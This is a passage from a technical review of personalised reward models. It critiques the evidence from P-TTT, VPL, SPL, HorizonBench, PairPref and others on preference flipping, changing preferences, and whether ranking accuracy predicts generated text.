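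A high flip rate could also come from a model whose rankings change after any edit to the history. P-TTT's flip rate is well above the 50% expected from random guessing, so instability is unlikely to explain all of it. Measuring the flip rate after a harmless edit, such as rewording the past answers, would be a better check, but Wang and colleagues don't report this.

### Embeddings that the reward model ignores

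Reward models that represent the user as an embedding can fail in a similar way. VPL trains its encoder and reward model together with

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + β · KL(embedding distribution ‖ standard normal distribution).

The second term is zero when the encoder returns the standard normal distribution for every user. If the reward model doesn't use the embedding, this doesn't worsen the first term, so training can settle on this solution. Kim and Kim measure the collapse by counting active units, the numbers in the embedding whose average value differs noticeably between users' histories. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β they tried. Its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for a shared reward model.

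An embedding can also vary between users without improving accuracy. On UF-P-2, with the best setting of β, 91% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 62.7%, against 62.6% for the shared model. This difference is far smaller than the 10% to 25% improvement over earlier methods that Poddar and colleagues reported when they introduced VPL.

Kim and Kim use the imaginary opposite of each user to prevent the collapse. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds a penalty to the loss:

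penalty = ½ · [1 + cos(μ, μ′)] + ½ · η · [1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)].

Here μ is the mean of the user's embedding and ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, while μ′ and ℓ′ are the same quantities for the opposite user. The weight η is unrelated to the step size η in P-TTT. The penalty is lowest when swapping the labels reverses the direction of μ and leaves that of ℓ unchanged. SPL also reshapes the distribution so that it needn't be a simple bell curve, and lets the reward model rely less on an embedding that carries little information.

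On UF-P-4, SPL raised accuracy to 61.6% with Llama-3.2-3B and 62.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, with 82% and 96% of the units active, respectively. Reversing a random quarter of the labels hardly changed the smaller model's accuracy, which was 61.4%. The swap penalty's contribution is less clear. Removing it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3 points, but the larger model's only from 62.2% to 62.1%.

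SPL did much worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison, scoring close to the shared reward model. They used smaller base models and four past pairs for each question, while Kim and Kim used up to eight. SPL's advantage over a shared model also shrank in Kim and Kim's own experiments, to 58.1% against 56.9%, when it had only two to four pairs. The UF-P-2 results can't be compared directly, because a shared model scored about 62% in Kim and Kim's paper and 50% in Wang and colleagues'. This is probably because Kim and Kim kept pairs on which the two types agree. Their version has 55,636 training examples, while Wang and colleagues' has 7,516.

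Neither paper reports a flip rate for SPL. An embedding that mirrors the user's choices doesn't guarantee that the reward model's ranking will flip, since the model may still give more weight to the answer's general quality than to the embedding.

### Whether a model can learn to read the choices

Wang and colleagues suggest that the low flip rate may reflect an intrinsic limitation of putting past choices in the prompt. Two very small models are weak evidence for this, since a larger model may be better at connecting a label with the right answer in a long prompt.

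Size alone is probably not enough. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave a description of the user to Qwen3-4B, a general model eight times the size of the smaller model here, and asked it to compare candidate texts. Its choices matched the user's preferences 49.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the paper defined those preferences by how many words a text shared with a reference, which is hard to infer from a description.

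Training seems to matter more. In *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, Jin, Li and colleagues built a synthetic test in which either answer can be right, depending on the feedback in the prompt. General language models struggled to rank answers and to write them. Fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did better, and Jin and colleagues call fine-tuning "almost necessary". *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding a raw user profile to the input of standard reward models lowered their accuracy, because those models had not been trained with one.

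The models that Wang and colleagues tested didn't learn to use the labels, even though they had been trained on histories. ICRM, which also reads labelled pairs in its prompt, did follow reversed labels, so not every model that reads choices in its prompt has this limitation. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a language model to infer a user's reward from a few labelled choices. For writing text, *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found that a history in the prompt worked better than any reward-guided method once the language model had at least 3 billion parameters.

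If memorised histories are the problem, changing the training data might help. Each training question could appear twice with the same four past pairs, once with the original labels and once with both the labels and the correct answer reversed. The past questions alone would then not predict the answer, so the model could lower its loss only by using the labels. Wang and colleagues tried adding an instruction but did not try changing the training data in this way.

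### What simulated users make easier

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that tests with simulated users may overestimate what personalised systems can do. UF-P-2 is particularly easy in one respect, because the reward model only has to identify which of two types the user belongs to, and it has seen both in training. PersonalLLM is harder because half of its 2,000 test questions come from 20 users absent from training. However, Wang and colleagues report only the combined accuracy, so P-TTT's accuracy for new users is unknown.

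The flip test depends on simulated users because it needs a rule that gives the right answer after the labels are reversed. Nobody knows what a real person with the opposite history would choose, and reversing the choices of someone who likes brief, accurate answers would describe a person who wants long, inaccurate ones. An experimenter could still reverse the histories of the real users in PRISM and count how many rankings change, but couldn't say how many should change.

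## Preferences that change, and situations that suspend them

A user's past choices can mislead a reward model even when nobody has swapped the labels. The user's taste may have changed, or the present situation may call for something else. Two benchmarks from 2026, HorizonBench and *PairPref*, cover these cases. Both mainly test assistants that choose or write replies, so they provide only indirect evidence about trained reward models.

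A preference has **changed** if the user no longer holds it, and is **suspended** if the user still holds it but has a reason not to act on it now. For example, a user's preference has changed if they liked long explanations as a student but have wanted short ones since starting a busy job. If a user who likes long explanations has two minutes before a meeting, that preference is only suspended, and they will want long explanations again tomorrow.

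The difference between a changed preference and a temporary exception matters when a reward model learns from past choices. Suppose a user's first three choices favoured long answers, the latest favoured a short one, and each choice shifts the margin by 0.3 (the numbers are invented). The simplified form of P-TTT, Wang and colleagues' method, adds up these shifts regardless of their order, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in favour of long answers. That is right if the latest choice was an exception, but wrong if the preference has changed. Counting the latest choice four times gives 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which favours short answers and is right only if the preference has changed. No fixed weighting suits both cases, so the model needs information about why the latest choice was different.

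### PrefEval

An earlier benchmark, PrefEval (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*), measures only whether an assistant follows a preference that still holds. It pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions where a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says that they don't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms (stated outright, implied by a choice between options, or mentioned in passing), which makes 3,000 items. Unrelated conversations separate the preference from the question.

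Six models from 2023 and 2024 followed a stated preference 62% to 80% of the time when the question came almost immediately, but only 10% to 17% of the time after ten turns. For implied preferences, the ten-turn range was 6% to 11%. A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised the ten-turn results for stated preferences to between 46% and 99%, so the models could usually still find the preference but didn't apply it unprompted. Newer models have the same problem over longer conversations. On restaurant questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 71% after ten turns but 5% after 300.

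Zhao and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user contradicted an earlier preference. Two Claude 3 models followed the later preference more often than when the conversation contained no other preference. But the user stated the new preference outright, so a model could succeed by relying on the most recent statement. Every PrefEval question also calls for following the preference, so a model that always did so would get full marks. In HorizonBench, the user doesn't announce the new preference when an old one changes, and in *PairPref*, following the preference is wrong half the time.

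### A hidden state that changes

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, describe a user by a hidden state u, which lists their current preferences. The state stays the same until a life event changes part of it. At time t, the reward for reply r to message x is

R(x, r; uₜ),

so the same reply can earn a high reward in September and a low one in December. The model sees only the past conversations, Hₜ, and has to score replies with s(r | Hₜ, x). It is correct if the reply with the highest true reward also gets the highest score. In this notation, a changed preference is a change in uₜ, while a suspended one is a change in x with uₜ the same.

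HorizonBench has the form of a test for personalised reward models, with five answers instead of two. In the experiments, however, general language models picked one of the five directly.

Real conversations can't supply the correct answers, because nobody knows the user's state at each point. Li and colleagues therefore start from the states and produce the conversations from them:

1. A program generates six months of life events. Each event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences, and a language model invents the event and the new preferences together.
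2. A language model writes conversations that fit the user's state at the time. One of them mentions the life event without naming the new preferences, although later conversations may reveal them.
3. After a long gap, the user asks for something to which the preference applies. A language model writes five replies that suit different preferences.

A question is **static** if the user's preference has stayed the same since they first expressed it, and **evolved** if it has changed. One of the wrong replies to an evolved question fits the old preference, if the user had expressed it.

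In one example, a restaurant owner asks for support after a breakup and responds well to stories and imagery. Several life events later, the generator changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, while the reply that follows her old preference describes an advocate walking to City Hall at dawn.

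This example may not involve a change. Someone could always have liked stories after a breakup and practical steps before a debate. The history alone is not enough to tell whether the preference changed, and the benchmark counts it as a change because the generator recorded one.

### Results on HorizonBench

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Of the questions, 1,761 are static and 2,484 are evolved. The average history contains about 4,300 turns, or 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of them.

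| Model | Static | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.8% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Average of all 25 | 27.9% | 25.1% |

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because a filter kept only questions that five language models all answered wrongly without the full history. The filter removes questions that are easy to answer without that history, but it also favours questions whose right answer looks unlikely to anyone who doesn't know the user.

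All 25 models did worse on evolved questions than on static ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. They got more than 70% of the static questions wrong, so most of the difficulty does not come from change.

**Choosing the old preference.** On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers suited the user's old preference. An even spread over the four wrong replies would give 25%. Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to update their beliefs about the user. But the excess comes almost entirely from the questions generated by o3, where the rate was 38.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash generated the rest, more than three quarters of the total, and the rates on their questions were 25.7% and 24.6%, close to an even spread.

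Other versions of the test gave higher rates, including 54.3% with a less strict filter and 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. The rate evidently depends a lot on how the experimenters make and select the questions. The 25% baseline also assumes that a model without the user's history would choose each of the four wrong replies equally often. Counting how often models choose the outdated reply without that history would test this assumption.

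**Stating the change.** A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models fail to infer changes. It used 200 evolved questions and two newer models:

| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the new preference | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Stating the new preference helped, especially for GPT-6 Astra. Some of Gemini 4 Argon's 11-point gain may have another cause, since adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place raised its accuracy by 4.6 points. GPT-6 Astra still got 51% of the questions wrong when the user had stated the new preference, so failing to infer the change can't be its only problem.

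Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 10 points lower on evolved questions when it was given only the ten turns from the history that best matched the question's keywords. A conversation about a new job doesn't mention how the user likes to get advice, so a keyword search based on the question rarely finds it. A personalised reward model that receives only the past choices most similar to the new question would probably miss such events too.

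### The same preference in two situations

Each of the 1,227 pairs in *PairPref* consists of one preference, one request and two situations. The preference should guide the reply in one situation and not in the other. The model receives the preference as a written statement, among 15 others, so it doesn't have to infer the preference from choices.

In one pair, a user who enjoys only extremely hot food is at a noodle place and asks what to order. In one situation, nobody shares their bowl. In the other, they share it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The model chooses from the same four replies each time:

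| Reply | Role | Eating alone | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pot with extra chillies | Follows the preference | Right | Wrong |
| Hot pot at medium heat | Departs from the preference and acknowledges it | Wrong | Right |
| Mild beef noodle soup | Departs from the preference without acknowledging it | Wrong | Right |
| Check whether the restaurant still delivers | Answers a different request | Wrong | Wrong |

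A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses a right reply in both situations. A model that always follows the preference chooses the extra chillies both times, which is right when the user eats alone but wrong when they share, so it fails the pair. Over the whole benchmark, it would get 1,227 of 2,454 single items right, or 50%, and no pairs. A model that always chose the mild soup would get the same scores.

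Choosing at random would be right 25% of the time when the preference applies and 50% of the time when it is suspended, so it would get 37.5% of single items and 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5% of pairs right. Always following the preference scores higher than guessing on single items, even though it ignores the situation.

### Choosing a reply and writing one

The experimenters tested eight models, first with the four replies and then without them. In the writing test, another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each answer used the preference and whether it suited the situation. These are the results for four of the models:

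| Model | Chooses the preference when it applies | Chooses it when suspended | Pairs correct, choosing | Pairs correct, writing | Uses the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

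Grok 4.6 comes closest to always following the preference. When choosing, it got up to 59% of single items right but only 23.6% of pairs.

Models can sometimes choose the right reply without seeing the stored preferences, because the situations and replies contain clues to the answer. With all these preferences removed from the input, five models still chose the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations where it was right, and in only 2% to 3% of those where it was wrong.

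When the models wrote their own answers, they usually applied the preference in both situations. A stricter instruction, which explained that a true preference doesn't always apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's share of correct pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%. When the models chose from the replies instead, the same instruction made most of them follow preferences less often, even when they should have followed them.

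The written results depend on the judge, and no human checked its verdicts. They also exclude answers that offered a choice, such as one dish for eating alone and another for sharing. Such an answer can be sensible if the assistant isn't sure what suits the situation.

### Who decides that a preference should yield

In another pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Under the benchmark, the correct reply sets this preference aside. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply recommending the urn coffee when asked to choose, but when writing its own reply, it advised the user to spend the credit on food and get coffee elsewhere later. The judge counted this as a failure, though someone this particular about coffee might well prefer to go without.

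Language models decided where the preference applied in every pair. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked that the preference applied in one situation and not in the other. Two people later judged a sample of 200 pairs, after the researchers had revised situations in 107 of them. In 99.25% of situations, the two agreed on whether the preference applied, and both supported the original labels in 180 pairs. This shows that people can agree on such questions, but it doesn't validate the unrevised pairs used to score the models.

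The two people were less satisfied with the replies, and both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations where it was supposed to be right. The tested models chose it in 71% to 79% of these situations, so some of their apparent errors may come from unsuitable replies.

Agreement between annotators also can't establish what a particular user would want. One person orders mild food for a companion's sake, while another orders a separate bowl. The robot study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found similar differences between people. To train a personalised reward model, the user would have to label the data by choosing between the same two replies in both situations. These choices would be ordinary preference pairs with a stated context, and would show whether the user sets the preference aside when the situation changes.

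### What simulated histories leave out

Li and colleagues had three annotators check whether a user's new preference follows from a life event. The annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. The majority agreed with the benchmark's answer on 52 of 60 questions, and all three annotators agreed with it on 42. On those 42 questions, the 25 tested models averaged only 29.9%, so ambiguous events don't explain the low scores. But the annotators had an easier task than the models, because they knew which event mattered and which preference to consider.

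The 15% chance of change comes from a survey of 160 people. In 17.5% of the planned events that went ahead, two to five of six related ratings moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of 2 points, the figure would have been 45.7%, and with 4 points, 6.6%. The survey informs how often and how far simulated preferences move, but a language model determines the direction. A test built this way therefore partly measures whether one language model can predict the preference changes another generates for an event such as a new job.

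Simulated preferences also switch at a single event, whereas real ones may drift without any event or switch back. Both benchmarks end at the reply, but a real user who wanted a plan and got a story might say so, and that correction would be the clearest evidence of a change.

### How reward models respond to a user's state

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) did test trained reward models. The study used a language model to estimate psychological profiles from 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, then had reward models score identical replies for users with different profiles. The scores varied with the profile, but the direction differed between models. The same vulnerable user received the most favourable treatment from one model and the least favourable from another. Harry and colleagues warn that training on such scores could make language models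 prioritise or neglect vulnerable users by accident.

Scores for identical replies can't establish this, because the profile may only add the same amount to every reply's score, which changes neither the rankings nor the best policy.

Harry and colleagues also estimate that about 74% of the variation in the profiles lies within individuals rather than between them, which would make a fixed user profile a poor guide. However, that share includes measurement error. Their two ways of extracting a profile hardly agreed on individual traits (average correlation 0.06), so the error may be large.

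A better test would have the reward model rank two replies, such as a reassuring one and a direct one, and would describe the same user as anxious in one prompt and confident in the other. If the user wants reassurance only when anxious, the ranking should reverse.

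## Whether ranking accuracy predicts what the model writes

Most of the experiments so far measure how well a model ranks or chooses between existing answers, but a user only sees the text that a language model writes. Developers tend to assume that a reward model with higher ranking accuracy leads to better text. Two papers on personalisation draw opposite conclusions about this. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* reports almost no connection between ranking accuracy and the quality of the text, while *Personalized RewardBench* reports that scores on its own ranking test predict that quality.

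Both papers measure ranking accuracy and examine whether higher accuracy leads to better text. Neither changes a question's context in a controlled way to see whether the ranking changes as it should, so they can't show how much an unwarranted or missed change in ranking harms the text.

### Guiding each token

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* concentrates on reward-guided decoding, because fine-tuning a separate language model for every user would cost too much. It uses ARGS, a method from 2024. At each step, the language model π proposes its most probable next tokens, and each candidate token v gets the score

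score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ · r(x, y + v | z).

Here y is the answer so far, y + v is the same text with v added, and λ is the weight of the reward. The highest-scoring token becomes part of the answer, and the process repeats.

In an invented example, the language model gives "In" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.3 as the first word, and a reward model for a user who likes direct answers scores them 0.2 and 1.0. Each word's total is its log probability plus λ times its score. With λ = 1, the totals are −0.31 for "In" and −0.20 for "Yes", so the answer begins with "Yes". With λ = 0.5, they are −0.41 and −0.70, so it begins with "In".

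Ranking accuracy tests the reward model alone. The researchers also introduce **policy accuracy**, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the full rule used during generation scores the chosen answer higher. They add up the score of every token in an existing answer:

S(y) = Σₜ [log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) + λ · r(x, y₁…yₜ | z)].

Policy accuracy is closer to generation than ranking accuracy is, but it can change while the generated text stays the same. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an offset for each prompt undetermined, and this offset no longer cancels in policy accuracy. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens, the rejected one has 30 and λ = 0.5, adding 1 to every reward raises the chosen answer's total by 10 and the rejected answer's by 15, which may reverse the ranking. The same addition doesn't change the generated text, because every candidate token gets the same extra amount at each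 step.

The comparison with the unguided language model has a similar problem. The unguided model's score is the average log probability per token, while the guided model's score is a sum, which tends to favour shorter answers even when λ is zero. If the guided model is less accurate, the cause may be this difference in scoring rather than the reward.

### Summaries and conversations

The simplest dataset, TLDR, contains summaries of Reddit posts, and each of its users prefers one of two styles. The researchers trained reward models with 135 million parameters, adapted them to 31 new users, and combined each reward model with SmolLM2 language models of three sizes. The table leaves out the middle size, which gave similar results to the largest.

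| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE (personalised) | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg (personalised) | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU (personalised) | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Shared | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL (personalised) | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF (personalised) | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM (shared, trained to score tokens) | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
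| Shared, averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |
| None (unguided language model) | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRE, which gives each user their own weights for a set of shared base rewards, was the only reward model to beat the unguided language models by more than a negligible amount. It reached about 81% policy accuracy with every language model, compared with 62% to 65% without guidance. PAL had the highest ranking accuracy, 87.0%, but its design doesn't allow reward-guided decoding.

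The researchers compared the two measures using Kendall's τ. It is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. On TLDR, τ was between 0.08 and 0.31.

This range is imprecise because it comes from only eight methods. Two unrelated measures would typically give a τ about 0.29 away from zero, and a single method can matter a lot: removing LoRE changes τ for the 1.7B model from −0.14 to −0.52, calculated from the averages in the table. The published values are slightly higher, probably because they treat repeated training runs separately. The data rule out a close connection but are too few to show whether there is a weak one or none.

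Personalisation did worse on PRISM, which contains real people's conversations and choices. A shared reward model ranked 77.94% of pairs correctly, while PReF, the best personalised model, ranked 74.34%. These figures come from one test pair for each of 139 new users, so chance alone could move them by 3 or 4 points. On the full test set, the gap was smaller but personalisation still did not help, with the shared model scoring 64.5% and PReF 62.7%.

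Ranking accuracy was again weakly related to policy accuracy on PRISM, with τ between 0.17 and 0.29. VPL's ranking accuracy was about 10 points lower than the shared model's. It had the highest policy accuracy with the smallest language model, by 1.9 points, but was slightly behind with the two largest. The researchers call this "a complete ranking inversion", which overstates the result.

Some of the personalised methods may also have been at a disadvantage. The original PReF experiments used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini simulated 50 users' choices for every prompt, while real PRISM users rarely judge the same answers. The researchers also had to redesign PReF to score single answers, and they trained one version of LoRE without the pretrained reward model it normally starts from. LoRE's published code doesn't reproduce its original PRISM results because of a data preparation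 problem. The results are therefore better evidence about small reward models trained on sparse real data than about the best these methods can achieve.

### Titles that researchers wrote

Neither kind of accuracy requires the language model to write anything. To test what it writes, the researchers built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of academic papers. The chosen answer in each pair is the title that the paper's author wrote, and the rejected one is the real title of a paper with a similar abstract. The language model writes its own title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the author's, from 0 to 100.

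The reward models had 0.5 billion parameters, and the language models, from the Qwen2.5 family, had between 0.5 and 7 billion. These are some of the results:

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 7B | ROUGE-1, 0.5B | ROUGE-1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 40.3 | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 31.4 | 38.9 |
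| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 41.4 | 46.0 |
| LoRE, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 35.1 | 41.1 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 31.0 | 37.6 |
| Random past pairs in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past pairs in the prompt | – | – | 40.0 | 48.9 |

LoRE's ranking accuracy is almost 20 points below the shared reward model's, but the titles generated with each are equally close to the ones the authors wrote. Policy accuracy doesn't predict title quality any better. The reward model that averages over tokens has the highest policy accuracy, but its titles are much worse than the unguided model's. Across all methods, the correlation (τ) between ROUGE-1 and either measure of accuracy was between −0.16 and −0.02.

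The ROUGE-1 scores of the shared model, LoRE and MPU-Avg differ by at most 0.05 points at every size of language model, so the three probably led to nearly the same titles. This could happen if λ, the weight of the reward, was small. That is plausible because, for Pref-LaMP, the researchers picked the weight that gave the best combination of ROUGE-1, fluent text and policy accuracy, so a reward that damaged the titles would have received a low weight. A more accurate reward model can't improve the text much if its scores hardly affect the choice of tokens.

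The alternative to a reward model was to put eight of the user's past pairs in the prompt. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, prompts with pairs chosen for their similarity to the new abstract scored 2.9 points higher than the best reward-guided method. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, even these pairs slightly lowered the score.

The examples may help for reasons other than personal taste. They show the language model what academic titles look like, and an author's papers on similar subjects share technical terms that are likely to appear in the new title. Comparing the results with those from another author's examples on the same subject would show how much of the gain comes from personal taste.

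Earlier studies of reward-guided decoding often used the same reward model to guide the text and evaluate it. On Pref-LaMP, this makes guidance look almost perfect. The shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones in 99.9% of cases, although ROUGE-1 rose by only about half a point with the 7B model. GenARM's figure was 99.8%, and its titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 than the unguided ones. Guidance selects text that the reward model scores highly, so that model's high scores are weak evidence of what the user wants.

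The correct answers in Pref-LaMP are titles that real people wrote, which is an advantage. But a title depends mostly on the paper's subject and only partly on its author's style. The preference pairs mainly test whether a reward model can match a title to an abstract, which explains why a shared model reaches 85% without knowing the user. The language model already has the abstract, so better matching may not improve its titles. A good title can also share few words with the author's, and authors don't necessarily like their own title best. The weak link here between ranking accuracy and what the model writes may not hold for preferences such as brevity or warmth, which affect the whole answer.

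### Answers that meet or miss a user's needs

*Personalized RewardBench* uses questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier posts. Each question comes with about five aspects that the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in every pair, with instructions to cover these aspects in the chosen answer and avoid them in the rejected one. The 2,830 pairs are divided among arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

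In one example, a PhD student is bored with their research and asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation in which the student proposes a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests shifting the research towards topics that interest the student and leaves the supervisor out. Most readers would prefer the chosen answer regardless of who asked, because the rejected one doesn't answer the question.

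Human annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for how well they met the user's needs, and the rejected ones averaged between 1.44 and 1.49. The two groups were closer in general quality, with the chosen answers averaging at least 4.89 for helpfulness and the rejected ones at most 4.55.

These differences help explain how reward models could do fairly well in the main test, which gave them no information about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 72.4%, 75.9% and 75.5% of pairs in the three domains. With the list of aspects, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The researchers attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal needs that a reward model can't infer from the question alone. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

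Reward models designed for personalisation did no better. The researchers trained several on conversations from Chatbot Arena and gave them a description of each user. The best result with an 8-billion-parameter base was VPL's 70.5% on lifestyle questions. An ordinary reward model, internlm2-7b-reward, scored 71.7% on the same questions without a description of the user. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt VPL and PAL to work without a user's past choices.

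To test whether reward models relied on wording, the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite all the answers. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that they didn't rely heavily on wording, although stable accuracy can hide reversals in individual judgements that cancel out. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B also averages 68.5% in the main results but 62.0% on the unedited answers in this test. That gap is unexplained and larger than any change the rewriting caused.

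Style is also relevant. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "if", identified the chosen answer with 61% to 65% accuracy. The researchers consider this too low to explain the results, but several reward models scored only slightly higher.

### Six reward models and two ways to use them

To test whether these scores predict better text, the researchers used six general reward models for best-of-16 sampling with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. A larger language model then judged how well the answers covered the aspects each user wanted. Its verdicts had matched human judgements on 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs.

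The table averages the three domains. Without a reward model, the small language model scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| internlm2-20b | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

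The researchers describe ranking accuracy on their benchmark as "a faithful predictor" of the text. They compare the order of the six reward models using Spearman's ρ, which, like τ, is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On their benchmark, ρ was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. On two earlier personalised benchmarks, ρ was between 0.03 and 0.14 for the same reward models.

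None of these values is statistically significant, because with six reward models ρ would have to reach about 0.89. The researchers report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these reflect the number of questions, not the number of models. The result depends heavily on internlm2-1.8b, which has the lowest ranking accuracy but led to the second-best text. Without it, ρ would be 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. There is no good reason to exclude it, because a developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected one of the two most useful reward models.

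Another weakness of the PPO results is that the researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the language model close to its starting point. With two of the reward models, its average score fell below the untrained model's. With Skywork's 8B model, it scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other domains. These low scores probably reflect the missing penalty more than how well a reward model captures users' preferences.

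The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One found a ρ of 0.26 across six reward models, and the other found a τ between 0.08 and 0.31 across eight methods. Both results are compatible with a weak positive relation.

### Evidence from more reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence for general reward models. The benchmark's main tasks include mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and precise instructions. Each has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, mostly of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated closely with the quality of its picks (Pearson's r = 0.87). For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a Kendall's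 τ of about 0.67, far above the values for personalised reward models.

Part of the difference comes from the range of reward models. A relation is easier to see among 113 models with very different scores than among six, five of which are within 5 points of each other. The tasks also differ, because nothing in RewardBench 2 depends on who is asking. Everyone agrees on what counts as a correct solution, and a reward model that recognises one on the benchmark can also recognise one among 16 candidates.

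Reinforcement learning gave a less clear result, even for general reward models. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by PPO with 17 of them. The weakest reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even if these derived from the same base model, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B do. It also dropped when the prompts used to train the reward model differed from those used in PPO. These drops affected some of the most accurate reward models. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good results but not sufficient.

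The sensitivity to training prompts suggests a problem for personalisation, where a reward model often has to work with users and questions unlike those it learned from. Fine-tuning for personalisation doesn't require a separate language model for each user. Zhang and colleagues trained a single Llama 3.1 8B model with their personalised reward model, P-GenRM, and put each user's past preferences in the prompt. Repeating this with many personalised reward models of different accuracy would directly test whether ranking accuracy predicts what the language model writes.

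### Scoring unfinished answers

Much of the gap between 0.87 and the weak relations found for reward-guided decoding may come from how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling applies the reward model to complete answers, like those in its training data, while reward-guided decoding applies it to unfinished answers, which is itself a change of context.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers can give any scores at all to partial ones. The loss contains only the scores of complete answers, so it stays the same whatever happens to the rest. In this invented example, two reward models judge a short and a long answer for a user who likes short ones:

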